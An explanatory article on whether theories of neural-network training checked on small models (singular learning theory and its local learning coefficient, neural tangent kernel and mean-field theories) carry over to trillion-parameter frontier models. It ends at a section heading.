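# Whether theories of neural network training checked on small models hold for frontier models

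## Small models, frontier models and what it means for a theory to scale

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the network makes predictions on examples, and a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Engineers can train enormous networks this way and forecast fairly well how much a larger training run will lower the average error. They have no comparable way to predict which solution training will reach among the many that fit the data about equally well, or when a particular skill will appear.

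Two families of theory try to explain how neural networks train. Theories from statistical physics treat a network's parameters roughly as a physicist treats the molecules of a gas, and look for laws about averages that become exact as the number of parameters grows. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies the shape of the set of parameter values that fit the data well. Researchers have done exact checks of both on networks with at most about 100 million parameters. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, probably have a trillion or more.

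The gap matters because some researchers want to use these theories for safety. In a review of its work in early 2025, Timaeus, a research organisation formed in October 2023 around singular learning theory, said it hoped to read a model's internal structure from how its error changes when its parameters change, and to choose training data that steers which structures form. It had also begun work with the UK AISI, a government body that tests AI models, on telling whether a model passes a test by rote or by a skill that carries over to new cases. These methods would be most useful on large models, because those are the ones people worry about most.

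### Training a network

The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment in a text, and its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. If the model gave the correct word a probability of one half, the loss on that word is 0.69. If it gave a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6.

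A network with two parameters is enough to show the rest. Let it take an input x and output a·b·x, and let the only training example be x = 1 with the right answer 1. With squared error, the loss is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. At a = b = 2, the loss is 9 and both slopes are 12. Gradient descent moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. With a learning rate (step size) of 0.05, each parameter drops by 0.6, from 2 to 1.4, and the loss falls to 0.92. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, while Adam, a common choice for language models, also rescales each parameter's step based on the size of its recent gradients. Large training runs compute each gradient on a small random batch of examples, so the steps are noisy.

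A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment of training. In the example, (2, 2) and (1.4, 1.4) are the first two checkpoints. Researchers who study how a network develops need checkpoints because a finished model contains no record of its earlier parameters.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers that combine attention with a feed-forward block. Attention lets the computation at one word draw on earlier words. In "the cat chased its", for example, it can carry information from "cat" to "its". The feed-forward block processes each word separately.

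### Curvature, and distributions over parameters

Training in the two-parameter network can end at (1, 1), (2, ½) or (10, 0.1), because every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss. These pairs form a curved valley floor in the loss landscape, and much of the theory concerns the shape of such valleys.

Researchers usually describe that shape with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It gives the curvature in each direction, which is how fast the slope changes along that direction. At (1, 1) the slope is zero in every direction, but all four entries of the Hessian are 2. Its eigenvalues, the curvatures along its principal directions, are 4 and 0, and the 0 is the curvature along the valley. The largest eigenvalue, here 4, is called the sharpness. At (10, 0.1) the sharpness is about 200, although the network makes exactly the same predictions there. Sharpness therefore depends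 on how the parameters encode a solution as well as on what the solution does, which complicates any claim that flat solutions are better.

The Fisher information is a matrix that measures how strongly small parameter changes alter the model's predictions. If the example network's output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the Fisher matrix at (1, 1) is a 2×2 matrix of ones, with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue again means that changing the parameters in one direction has no first-order effect on the predictions, and it also means that the matrix cannot be inverted. Models with this property are called singular, and textbook statistics, which assumes an invertible Fisher matrix, does not apply to them.

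Both matrices describe the immediate neighbourhood of a point, while a probability distribution over parameters can describe a wider region. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior gives each parameter setting a weight proportional to its prior weight times exp(−nL), where L is the suitably scaled average loss and n is the number of examples. With 100 examples and equal prior weights, a setting with loss 0.01 gets about 37% of the weight of a setting with zero loss, and one with loss 0.1 gets less than 0.01%. Researchers who want to study one trained solution add a penalty for distance from it, which gives a localized posterior. Without the penalty, samples in the earlier example could move along the valley from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) and beyond.

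### How large the models are

Experiments in singular learning theory started with tiny networks. Timaeus's first progress update, from early 2024, covers a 50,000-parameter transformer that learned linear regression and a 3-million-parameter language model. Timaeus also reports there that researchers can accurately estimate the local learning coefficient in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. This coefficient measures how fast the volume of parameter settings whose loss is nearly as low shrinks as the allowed extra loss shrinks. Deep linear networks only multiply matrices together, and mathematicians have a formula for their exact coefficients, so researchers can check their estimates against it.

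No such formula exists for transformers, even at 3 million parameters. Researchers still studied larger transformers that others had released. They used Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, in sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 2, where they took measurements on the 9-billion-parameter model and reused the results on the 27-billion-parameter one.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are now far larger than that. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the French company's model has 1 trillion parameters and was trained for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors. Mistral released the weights later in the month of the model's debut, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. A model from the Beijing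 company Moonshot AI had already reached that size in July 2025, according to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). Its successor has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) described it in July 2026 as the largest open-weight model so far.

These three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word fragment. Kimi K3 has 896 blocks called experts in its expert layers and uses 16 of them for each fragment, so about 104 billion parameters are active. The total parameter count is the natural one for a theory about the shape of the loss, because the loss over a whole training set depends on every expert. The active count matters more for the compute needed to run the model.

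Makers of closed models do not publish their models' sizes, so outsiders have to estimate them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) does this by testing how many obscure facts a model knows. A model cannot work out the founding year of an obscure museum by reasoning, so it has to store the fact, which takes parameters. Li put 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity to 93 open models with known sizes from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Applying the same relationship to closed models gives estimates of about 4.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (90% interval 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and about 3.5 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (1.1 to 11.2 trillion). Both models have since had successors.

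Even these wide intervals are probably too narrow. Above about a trillion parameters, the line is fitted to only two models of known size. The method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at 236 billion parameters, down from 892 billion for the older Opus 4.5, which Li attributes to refusals.

The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Two readers then reran the code and published their findings on the forum LessWrong in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026). Contrary to the paper's description, the code rounded negative scores up to zero, which favored small models because they guess wrongly more often. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval from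 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. For Kimi K2.5, which is known to have 1.04 trillion parameters, the original method estimated 3.1 trillion and the corrected one 0.68 trillion. The readers presented the 1.5 trillion estimate as evidence that the method is fragile and expressed no confidence in the number itself. Li agreed in a reply, listing defensible scoring choices that gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and wrote that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The 4.7 trillion estimate comes from a later revision of the paper.

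| Models | Parameters | Multiple of 100 million | Basis for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language transformer | about 3 million | 0.03 | Timaeus |
| Deep linear networks with known answers | up to 100 million | 1 | Timaeus |
| Pythia, in the sizes studied | up to 6.9 billion | 69 | developer's count |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion and 27 billion | 90 and 270 | developer's count |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion (49 billion active) | 10,000 | Franzen |
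| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion active) | 28,000 | Moonshot AI |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion | 11,000 to 112,000 | estimate by Li |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 0.26 to 15.1 trillion | 2,600 to 151,000 | both estimates' 90% intervals: Li; *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* |

The uncertainty about the sizes of closed models makes little difference when judging a theory of training. Even at the lowest figure in the table, GPT-5.5 is 2,600 times the size of the largest network on which anyone has checked an estimate of the local learning coefficient against a known answer.

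### Three questions about scale

"Does the theory scale?" can mean several things, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different questions. It helps to keep these apart:

1. Can anyone compute the quantity at this size?
2. Is the computed number right?
3. Does the conclusion drawn from small models still hold?

Suppose researchers estimate how much the loss typically rises around a trained solution by drawing samples from the localized posterior. On a trillion-parameter model, they set the sampler's steps too small, so it covers only a tenth of the distance it should. If the loss is bowl-shaped around the solution, it rises with the square of the distance, so their estimate is a hundred times too low. The computation still runs without failing, and repeated runs agree because they all have the same fault.

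Even if someone fixes the sampler and gets the right value at every checkpoint, the results may be harder to interpret in a large model. In a small model, bends in the curve of that value over training may have lined up with the learning of separate skills. A large model might learn thousands of skills at overlapping times, which would smooth out the bends, and researchers could no longer use them to tell when the model learned each skill.

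In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had scaled its methods to models with billions of parameters, and that a few hundred samples from a handful of sampling runs often gave "consistent measurements". This is good evidence that the quantity can be computed at this size, but weaker evidence that the measurements are accurate, since the faulty sampler described above would also give consistent results. Timaeus counted the experiments on small networks as support for the theory's basic predictions, but said they do not establish whether the techniques will scale to frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters. It planned to reach tens of billions of parameters during 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions. By 2026, published measurements had reached models with 9 billion parameters.

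Being unable to compute a quantity for a large model does not show that a theory is wrong. Some theories make predictions that anyone who trains large models can check from ordinary training records, without computing a Hessian or sampling from a posterior. One example is a prediction of how the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider.

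## Singular learning theory and its assumptions

Under certain conditions, singular learning theory relates the local learning coefficient (LLC) to the solutions a Bayesian learner favours. Language-model training only partly meets those conditions.

### How volume shrinks near a minimum

For a given minimum of the loss, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε above that minimum. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast V(ε) shrinks as ε decreases.

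In the simplest case there is one parameter w, and the loss exceeds its minimum by K(w) = w². The set where K(w) ≤ ε runs from −√ε to √ε, so its volume shrinks like ε^(1/2). In the regular case of textbook statistics, there are d parameters and the loss has positive curvature in every direction. The set is then an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so its volume shrinks like ε^(d/2).

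*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses the example K(u, v) = (u + v)², which is singular. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change K, so the settings with K ≤ ε form a strip along the line u = −v. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, and its length within a fixed neighbourhood does not depend on ε. Its area therefore shrinks like ε^(1/2), although there are two parameters.

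A direction can also be flat and still affect K. If K(u) = u⁴, then u can range up to ε^(1/4) on either side, so the direction contributes 1/4 to the exponent. The Hessian is zero there, as it would be if u had no effect, so curvature alone cannot be used to distinguish a contribution of 1/4 from a contribution of 0.

| Excess loss K | Parameters | Exponent | Factor by which the volume shrinks when ε falls 100-fold |
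|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 1/2 | 10 |
| u² + v² | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| (u + v)² | 2 | 1/2 | 10 |
| u⁴ | 1 | 1/4 | 3.2 |
| u² + v⁴ | 2 | 3/4 | 32 |

The general law, for small ε, is

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(k−1),

where c is a constant, k is a whole number between 1 and d, and the exponent λ is the LLC. For a regular model with d parameters λ is d/2, and for a singular one it is usually smaller. The logarithm appears when flat sets cross. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example K(a, b) = a²b², which is zero along both axes. The area near that cross shrinks like ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε), so λ is 1/2 and k is 2.

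In the two-parameter network of the previous section, the LLC is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), while the sharpness differs. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that no smooth, invertible change of coordinates can alter the LLC. Such a change stretches volumes by a bounded factor, which affects c but does not change the exponent. The proof relies on ε going to zero, because at any fixed ε the volume depends on the coordinates.

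### The trade-off between loss and complexity

To compare two solutions after n examples, a Bayesian adds up the posterior weight, proportional to the prior weight times exp(−nL), in the neighbourhood of each. Around a minimum with loss L, settings with excess loss far below 1/n get almost the full weight exp(−nL), and settings with excess loss far above 1/n get almost none. The total is therefore roughly exp(−nL) times V(1/n), which is exp(−nL) · n^(−λ) if there is no logarithmic factor. Minus the natural logarithm of this total is the free energy:

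F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The solution with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight. Watanabe proved that the formula holds as n grows, with a correction of −(k − 1) log log n and a remainder that stays bounded. In a singular model λ can differ between minima, whereas in a regular model it is always d/2, so the second term doesn't affect which solution has the most weight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simple solution has loss 0.5 and LLC 5, and a complex one has loss 0.4 and LLC 25.

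| Examples n | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73 | 155 | simple |
| 1,000 | 535 | 573 | simple |
| 1,457 | 765 | 765 | neither |
| 2,000 | 1,038 | 990 | complex |
| 10,000 | 5,046 | 4,230 | complex |

The two solutions have equal free energy when n / log n equals the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss, here 20 / 0.1 = 200. The switch between them, which singular learning theorists call a phase transition, is abrupt because each solution's posterior weight depends exponentially on its free energy. At 1,400 examples the odds are about 130 to 1 for the simple solution, and at 1,500 they are about 40 to 1 for the complex one.

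"Simple" here means easy for a particular model to express, which can differ from the everyday meaning. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model that outputs w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x), where f₁ copies its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. The copying function has an LLC of 1/2 and the lookup table only 1/16, so the posterior puts more weight on the lookup table. Their intuition is that real networks behave more sensibly, because their parameters work more like the source code of a program than like a dial between two ready-made functions.

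### Estimating the coefficient

Mathematicians can derive exact LLCs for only a few kinds of network, so researchers have to estimate them for anything like a transformer. Even for networks with a single hidden layer, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives upper bounds for a broad class of smooth activation functions, and some of those bounds are above the true value.

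The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced perturbs the trained parameters w* and measures how much the loss rises:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average of L over the localized posterior − L(w*)).

The localized posterior gives each setting w a weight proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − (g/2)·|w − w*|²).

The number β is the inverse temperature. At β = 1 the loss has its ordinary Bayesian weight, and a smaller β, like a higher temperature in physics, lets samples reach settings with higher loss. The number g is the localization strength, which pulls the samples back towards w* like a spring.

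The estimator works because, when volume follows the law ε^λ, the average excess loss under weights exp(−tK) is λ/t. Multiplying by t, which stands for nβ, recovers λ. If K(w) = w², for example, the weights form a normal distribution with variance 1/(2t), so the average of w² is 1/(2t), and multiplying by t gives λ = 1/2. Watanabe showed that β = 1/log n is the value at which the average of nL agrees with the free energy in its leading terms. Lau and colleagues extend that argument to the version with the spring, but only conjecture that the resulting coefficient equals the LLC. They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), and whether it samples correctly has to be tested separately.

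If the loss is quadratic, the estimator's output can be worked out exactly. Along a direction with curvature m, the excess loss at distance u is mu²/2, so the weight is exp(−(tm + g)u²/2). That is a normal distribution with variance 1/(tm + g). The average excess loss is then m / (2(tm + g)), and multiplying by t and adding up the directions gives

estimated LLC = ½ × the sum of tm / (tm + g) over all curvatures m.

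A direction contributes nearly one half if its curvature is far above g/t, and almost nothing if the curvature is far below that. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) used t = 30 and g = 300 for the Pythia language models, so the threshold is a curvature of 10.

| Curvature m | Contribution at t = 30, g = 300 | Contribution to the true LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
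| 100 | 0.455 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With settings like these, the estimate can be far from the LLC even if the sampling is perfect. A million directions of curvature 0.01 would add 500,000 to the LLC but only about 500 to the estimate. A direction along which the loss rises as u⁴ would add 0.25 to the LLC but only about 0.001 to the estimate, because the spring keeps the samples where u⁴ is negligible. The estimate again depends on the coordinates. In the two-parameter network, the formula gives 0.14 at (1, 1) and 0.48 at (10, 0.1), although the LLC is 0.5 at both points.

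The estimate would still be informative if the curvatures fell into two clearly separate groups, one large and one almost zero, because any threshold in the gap would give the same count. Ji and colleagues computed the curvatures of each of Pythia-1B's 144 components on a bracket-matching task and found no such gap. The count kept growing as they lowered the threshold, roughly as the 0.6 power of t/g over a hundredfold range.

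### Conditions on the training process

Watanabe's formula is a theorem, so how useful it is for language models depends on how well they meet its conditions. Some are mild. The parameters must lie in a bounded region, and the log-probabilities must be analytic functions of the parameters, meaning that they equal a convergent power series near every point. ReLU, a common activation function with a kink at zero, breaks this condition, but Levine notes that modern transformers often use smooth alternatives.

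The simplest versions of the theorem also assume that some parameter setting reproduces the true source of the data exactly, which no language model does for human text. A weaker condition is enough, namely that all the best settings make the same predictions and that the variability of the log-probability ratio between any setting and the best one is in proportion to its average. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable this weaker condition is for real data.

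Singular learning theory assumes that training examples are independent. Words in a text are not, and Urdshals and colleagues call the assumption "a severe theoretical weakness" for language. For pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, they treat each full context window as one example. This is a fair description of how training programs feed text to a model in shuffled chunks. But it makes the theory one of how well the model predicts chunks of internet text, and they say it is not strong enough to cover what the model can do when someone gives it a prompt.

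The LLC is defined only at a minimum. Developers of large models stop training when the compute budget runs out, and the parameters may then be on a slope or near a saddle, a point where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Levine points out that the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε above a saddle's does not shrink to zero as ε does, because it includes settings with lower loss than the saddle. The estimator still returns a number at such a point, but the number can be negative, which a volume exponent cannot be. Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the loss with the divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the perturbed model, which is zero at the checkpoint and never negative. The result then describes how precisely the parameters must be set to preserve the model's current behaviour, whether or not that behaviour fits the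 data well.

The largest gap is between the Bayesian learner that the theory describes and gradient descent. A posterior assigns probability to all regions of parameter space at once, so it can move from one solution to a distant one as soon as the distant one has lower free energy. Gradient descent starts at one point and follows the local slope, so a ridge between the two solutions may stop it. Levine calls it "a central open question" whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. Lau and colleagues suspect that the LLC matters for gradient descent too, but say that only the Bayesian case has a rigorous basis. Mathematicians have derived stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update. This makes a connection plausible but doesn't show that both end at the same solution.

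Researchers at Timaeus and elsewhere work with a more modest claim, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever gradient descent moves suddenly from one plateau to another, the posterior has a corresponding switch as the number of examples, n, grows. The hypothesis can be tested on small models, but it does not predict when in training the move will happen, because the number of examples in the theorem and the number of training steps are different quantities.

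### Vaintrob's objection

The theorem also requires the amount of data to grow without limit while the model stays the same size, and the flat directions to be exactly flat. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob challenges the relevance of both conditions. Vaintrob accepts Bayesian learning as a model of training and agrees that the formula becomes correct for any fixed network with enough data, but disputes how much data is enough.

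For example, with a standard normal prior, a direction of curvature m in parameter space adds ½ log(1 + nm) to the free energy, but the formula adds ½ log n. If m is a billionth and n is a trillion, the real contribution is 3.5 and the formula's is 13.8. The theorem is still true, because the difference stays bounded as n grows. But a model with a trillion parameters can have a trillion such directions, and the differences can add up to as much as the term the formula keeps. Vaintrob argues that at realistic amounts of data the errors could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. In the worst case, guaranteeing that the formula is accurate would take exponentially many examples.

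The second condition fails just as easily. Adding a tiny term to the earlier example gives K = (u + v)² + δ(u − v)², where δ is one billionth. K now curves in both directions, so the LLC is 1 instead of 1/2. But until n approaches a billion, there is too little data to detect the extra curvature, and the posterior behaves as if the exponent were still 1/2. The limit in the theorem therefore does not describe the behaviour that matters in practice. Vaintrob argues more generally that almost any small imperfection in the architecture or the data removes the singularity, apart from a few symmetries built into the network.

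Levine and Vaintrob disagree about how much those built-in symmetries matter. Levine attributes low LLCs largely to structural freedom. For example, if a column of one weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the matrix before it can take any value. Vaintrob considers the contribution of exact symmetries small compared with the effects researchers measure. Levine's example requires the column to be exactly zero. If it is only close to zero, changing the row still changes the loss slightly, which is the situation Vaintrob describes.

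Vaintrob concedes that worst-case bounds are a weak argument on their own, since many approximations work far better than anyone can guarantee. He therefore adds two cases in which the theory's prediction fails. One is a network that learns modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number). A different theory, which treats each neuron's weights as random draws from a common distribution, predicts the Bayesian result for this network, and experiments confirm the prediction. The leading term of the free energy grows with the number of neurons and does not come from a basin around any singularity. Its coefficient is the value of an integral, whereas singular learning theory requires a rational number.

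The other case is approximating a large weight matrix by the product of two thinner ones. The outcome depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent components. Singular learning theory gives a clear answer if some of them are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, according to Vaintrob, most of them decrease gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to a power of i between i^(−0.3) and i^(−0.5). Setting the small ones to zero and applying the formula then gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. The essay leaves out most of this calculation, so the case is harder to check than modular addition. But Ji and colleagues later found a smooth range of curvatures in Pythia-1B, which is the kind of spectrum the argument depends on.

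Urdshals and colleagues, who include Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet of Timaeus, acknowledge part of the problem. They write that β = 1/log n is the only principled temperature, that it did not allow stable estimates in their experiments, and that changing the temperature changes the estimate. They cite a proof by Chen and Murfet that the temperature sets how finely sampling can resolve the loss landscape. On that reading, the estimate of 1/2 in the δ example is correct at coarse resolution, even without an exact singularity. Urdshals and colleagues add that this effect is not yet fully understood, so they compare estimates only within one model over training, with all settings held fixed.

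The two sides are closer than the objection suggests. Vaintrob praises Timaeus's experiments and proposes describing them in terms from physics, treating the LLC estimate as a heat capacity, which measures how average energy changes with temperature. The estimate can still track what a network learns, but the theorem's guarantee about which solution the posterior will prefer does not apply to it. That guarantee was the main reason to expect results from small models to carry over to large ones.

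### The extension to reinforcement learning

The theorem also assumes one fixed loss and one fixed source of data. Developers of language models usually follow pretraining with fine-tuning on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or actions and receives a reward for good ones. The objective changes between stages, and during reinforcement learning the data also change because the model generates them. In singular models, even a small change in the data can alter the geometry drastically. Urdshals and colleagues say their framework has yet to explain any capabilities that models gain after pretraining.

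Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, remove part of this limitation. They replace the loss with the regret, which is the gap between the best achievable average reward and the reward the current policy earns. A policy is the rule by which the model chooses actions. Each example is now one complete episode. Different versions of the policy may have generated different episodes, so the examples are independent but do not share one distribution. To correct for this, they reweight each episode by how much more or less likely the policy under study would have been to produce it. They then prove a free-energy formula of the same form, with regret G in place of loss:

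F ≈ nG + λ log n.

The proof requires a new condition, that no possible episode earns more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the model can represent an optimal policy. It fails in a game of chance, where a lucky episode can earn more than that average. Writing a single answer is deterministic, since each chosen word is added to the text, but a model that interacts with users or searches the web faces unpredictable responses. It is also much harder to defend the assumption that the model can represent an optimal policy for open-ended tasks than for a small game.

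Their experiment used such a game, in which a mouse moves through an 11-by-11 grid and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. There are only 14,520 possible states, so the regret can be computed exactly. Training passed through three plateaus. On the first, the mouse moved up or left at random. On the second, it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. On the third, it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Over 25 trained networks, the average LLC estimate was about 28 on the first plateau, 126 on the second and 329 on the third, while the regret fell from each plateau to the next.

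That is the order the free-energy formula predicts, from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. However, the networks were trained by gradient descent, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how its path relates to their generalized posterior. The LLC estimate also drifted downwards on the last plateau while the policy hardly changed. They attribute this to training moving the network to a simpler encoding of the same policy, so an LLC estimate can change without visibly changing the model's behavior.

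## Statistical-physics theories and the limits they are derived in

Singular learning theory keeps the network fixed and lets the number of examples grow. Theories from statistical physics mostly let the network grow instead.

### Why physicists take limits

If someone tosses N coins and scores +1 for heads and −1 for tails, the average score is typically about 1/√N from zero. That is 0.1 for 100 coins and about 3 × 10^(−13) for 10^25 coins, roughly the number of molecules in a large glass of water. Physicists can therefore describe the water with a few averages, such as temperature and pressure, and ignore individual molecules. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but is accurate for real volumes of gas.

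The basic tool is the Boltzmann distribution, which gives a state with energy E a probability proportional to exp(−E/T) at temperature T. If the prior weights are equal, the Bayesian posterior from the previous section has the same form, with nL as the energy and T = 1. Sharp phase transitions exist only in the limit of infinitely many parts, because the free energy of a finite system varies smoothly with temperature and has no true kinks (Hohm, 2026, *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*). A bucket of water is finite, but it freezes so abruptly that nobody could distinguish the smooth curve from a jump.

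One approach treats training as a gas that has settled into equilibrium. In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...* (2025), Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues derive an exact ideal gas law this way. The pressure is the strength of weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), the volume is half the squared length of the parameter vector, and the temperature depends on the learning rate and the gradient noise. The derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent with constant settings, equally strong noise in every direction, and a network whose output does not change when all its weights are scaled by the same factor. Real gradient noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), Huang and Deng note that with such noise the parameters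 may keep circulating after the loss has levelled off, which a gas in equilibrium does not do.

Other theories make no assumption of equilibrium and follow training step by step from random initial weights.

### The neural tangent kernel

The two-parameter network in the first section had the output a·b·x. A two-layer linear network of width N adds up N such products:

f(x) = s · (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_N b_N) · x.

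The hidden features are aᵢx, and s is a scaling factor. Each aᵢ and bᵢ starts as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The training example is again x = 1 with the right answer 1, and the loss is ½(f − 1)².

The N products have random signs, so their sum is typically about √N. Choosing s = 1/√N gives an output of order 1 at the start, which seems natural. Suppose the output happens to start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The slope of the loss for aᵢ is −bᵢ/√N, so one step changes aᵢ by 0.1·bᵢ/√N. For N = 10,000, that is typically 0.001. The output still changes noticeably, because all N small changes push it the same way. Their total effect is

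0.1 × (average of aᵢ² + bᵢ²) ≈ 0.2.

The network's output has moved a fifth of the way to the right answer although its hidden features have hardly changed, a pattern theorists call lazy training.

The average in the formula is a small case of the neural tangent kernel. To compute the kernel for two inputs x and x′, take the output's slope with respect to each parameter at x, multiply it by the slope at x′, and sum the products over all parameters. The kernel determines how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. In general, both its initial value and its later changes depend on the random weights. With lazy scaling and infinite width, it doesn't depend on them and stays constant throughout training, at 2 in this example. Each step therefore closes 20% of the remaining gap, and the outputs are 0.20, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59.

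With a fixed kernel, training a network becomes kernel regression, an older statistical method with known solutions, so theorists can calculate how fast the loss falls and what error to expect on new data. In this limit, the width goes to infinity while the number of examples, the depth and the number of training steps stay fixed.

In the kernel limit, the network learns no features. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, prove that pretraining such a network gives no advantage over random weights when its features are reused for another task. Language models benefit greatly from pretraining, so the kernel cannot be a full account of how they learn. It may still describe fine-tuning, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to the lazy description during that stage.

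### Mean-field theory and features that move

Now let s = 1/N and multiply the learning rate by N, to 0.1·N. The slope for aᵢ is −bᵢ/N, so the first step changes aᵢ by 0.1·bᵢ at any width. The output again changes by about 0.2.

| Width N | Typical feature change, lazy scaling | Typical feature change, feature-learning scaling | Output change in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
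| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Two numbers, p and q, are still enough to describe the infinitely wide network. At every step, each aᵢ equals p times its own starting value plus q times the starting value of bᵢ, and the same holds with aᵢ and bᵢ swapped. Averaging over the neurons gives the output f = 2pq. Training starts at p = 1 and q = 0, and each step adds 0.1·(1 − f)·q to p and 0.1·(1 − f)·p to q. The outputs after the first four steps are 0.20, 0.36, 0.50 and 0.61, slightly ahead of the lazy network. The kernel grows from 2 to about 2.8 by the end of training. At width 10,000, the averages over neurons differ from their infinite-width values by only about 1%.

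Two numbers are not enough to describe a network with nonlinear neurons, so mean-field theory tracks the whole distribution of neuron parameters. Each neuron's parameters change in response to the network's error, which depends only on that distribution. Huang and Deng describe proofs that such a network approaches its best distribution exponentially fast, with an error per neuron of order 1/N at finite width. The proofs artificially add random noise that is equal in every direction, so they do not cover ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

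Deeper networks are harder to analyze because a large random matrix connects each hidden layer to the next. Dynamical mean-field theory, which physicists first developed for magnets with random couplings, replaces all the neurons in a layer with one representative neuron. Random signals drive this neuron, and its own past activity also affects it later through the rest of the network. The theorist guesses the statistics of the signals, simulates many copies of the neuron, recalculates the statistics from those copies, and repeats until the assumed and recalculated statistics agree. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) explains that this can work because, at infinite width, the neurons become statistically independent and the averages that link them stop fluctuating.

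These theories produce curves over training time. Correlation functions show how similar the network's internal responses to two inputs are, and response functions show how a small disturbance spreads. According to *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), a single quantity in these theories, an effective learning rate, determines whether the network trains lazily or learns features. Huang and Deng consider the method consistent with limits that mathematicians have derived in other ways. They add that nobody has a quantitative theory of the crossover between lazy training and feature learning at realistic widths.

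In transformers, the number of attention heads (separate copies of the attention calculation within a layer) can also go to infinity. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) proves that with H randomly drawn heads, the error is at most a constant times √(log H)/√H. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 heads per layer, for which this factor is about 0.22. The bound is this factor times the constant, so the guarantee is weak at 96 heads, although the limit may still be a good description.

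### The maximal update parametrization

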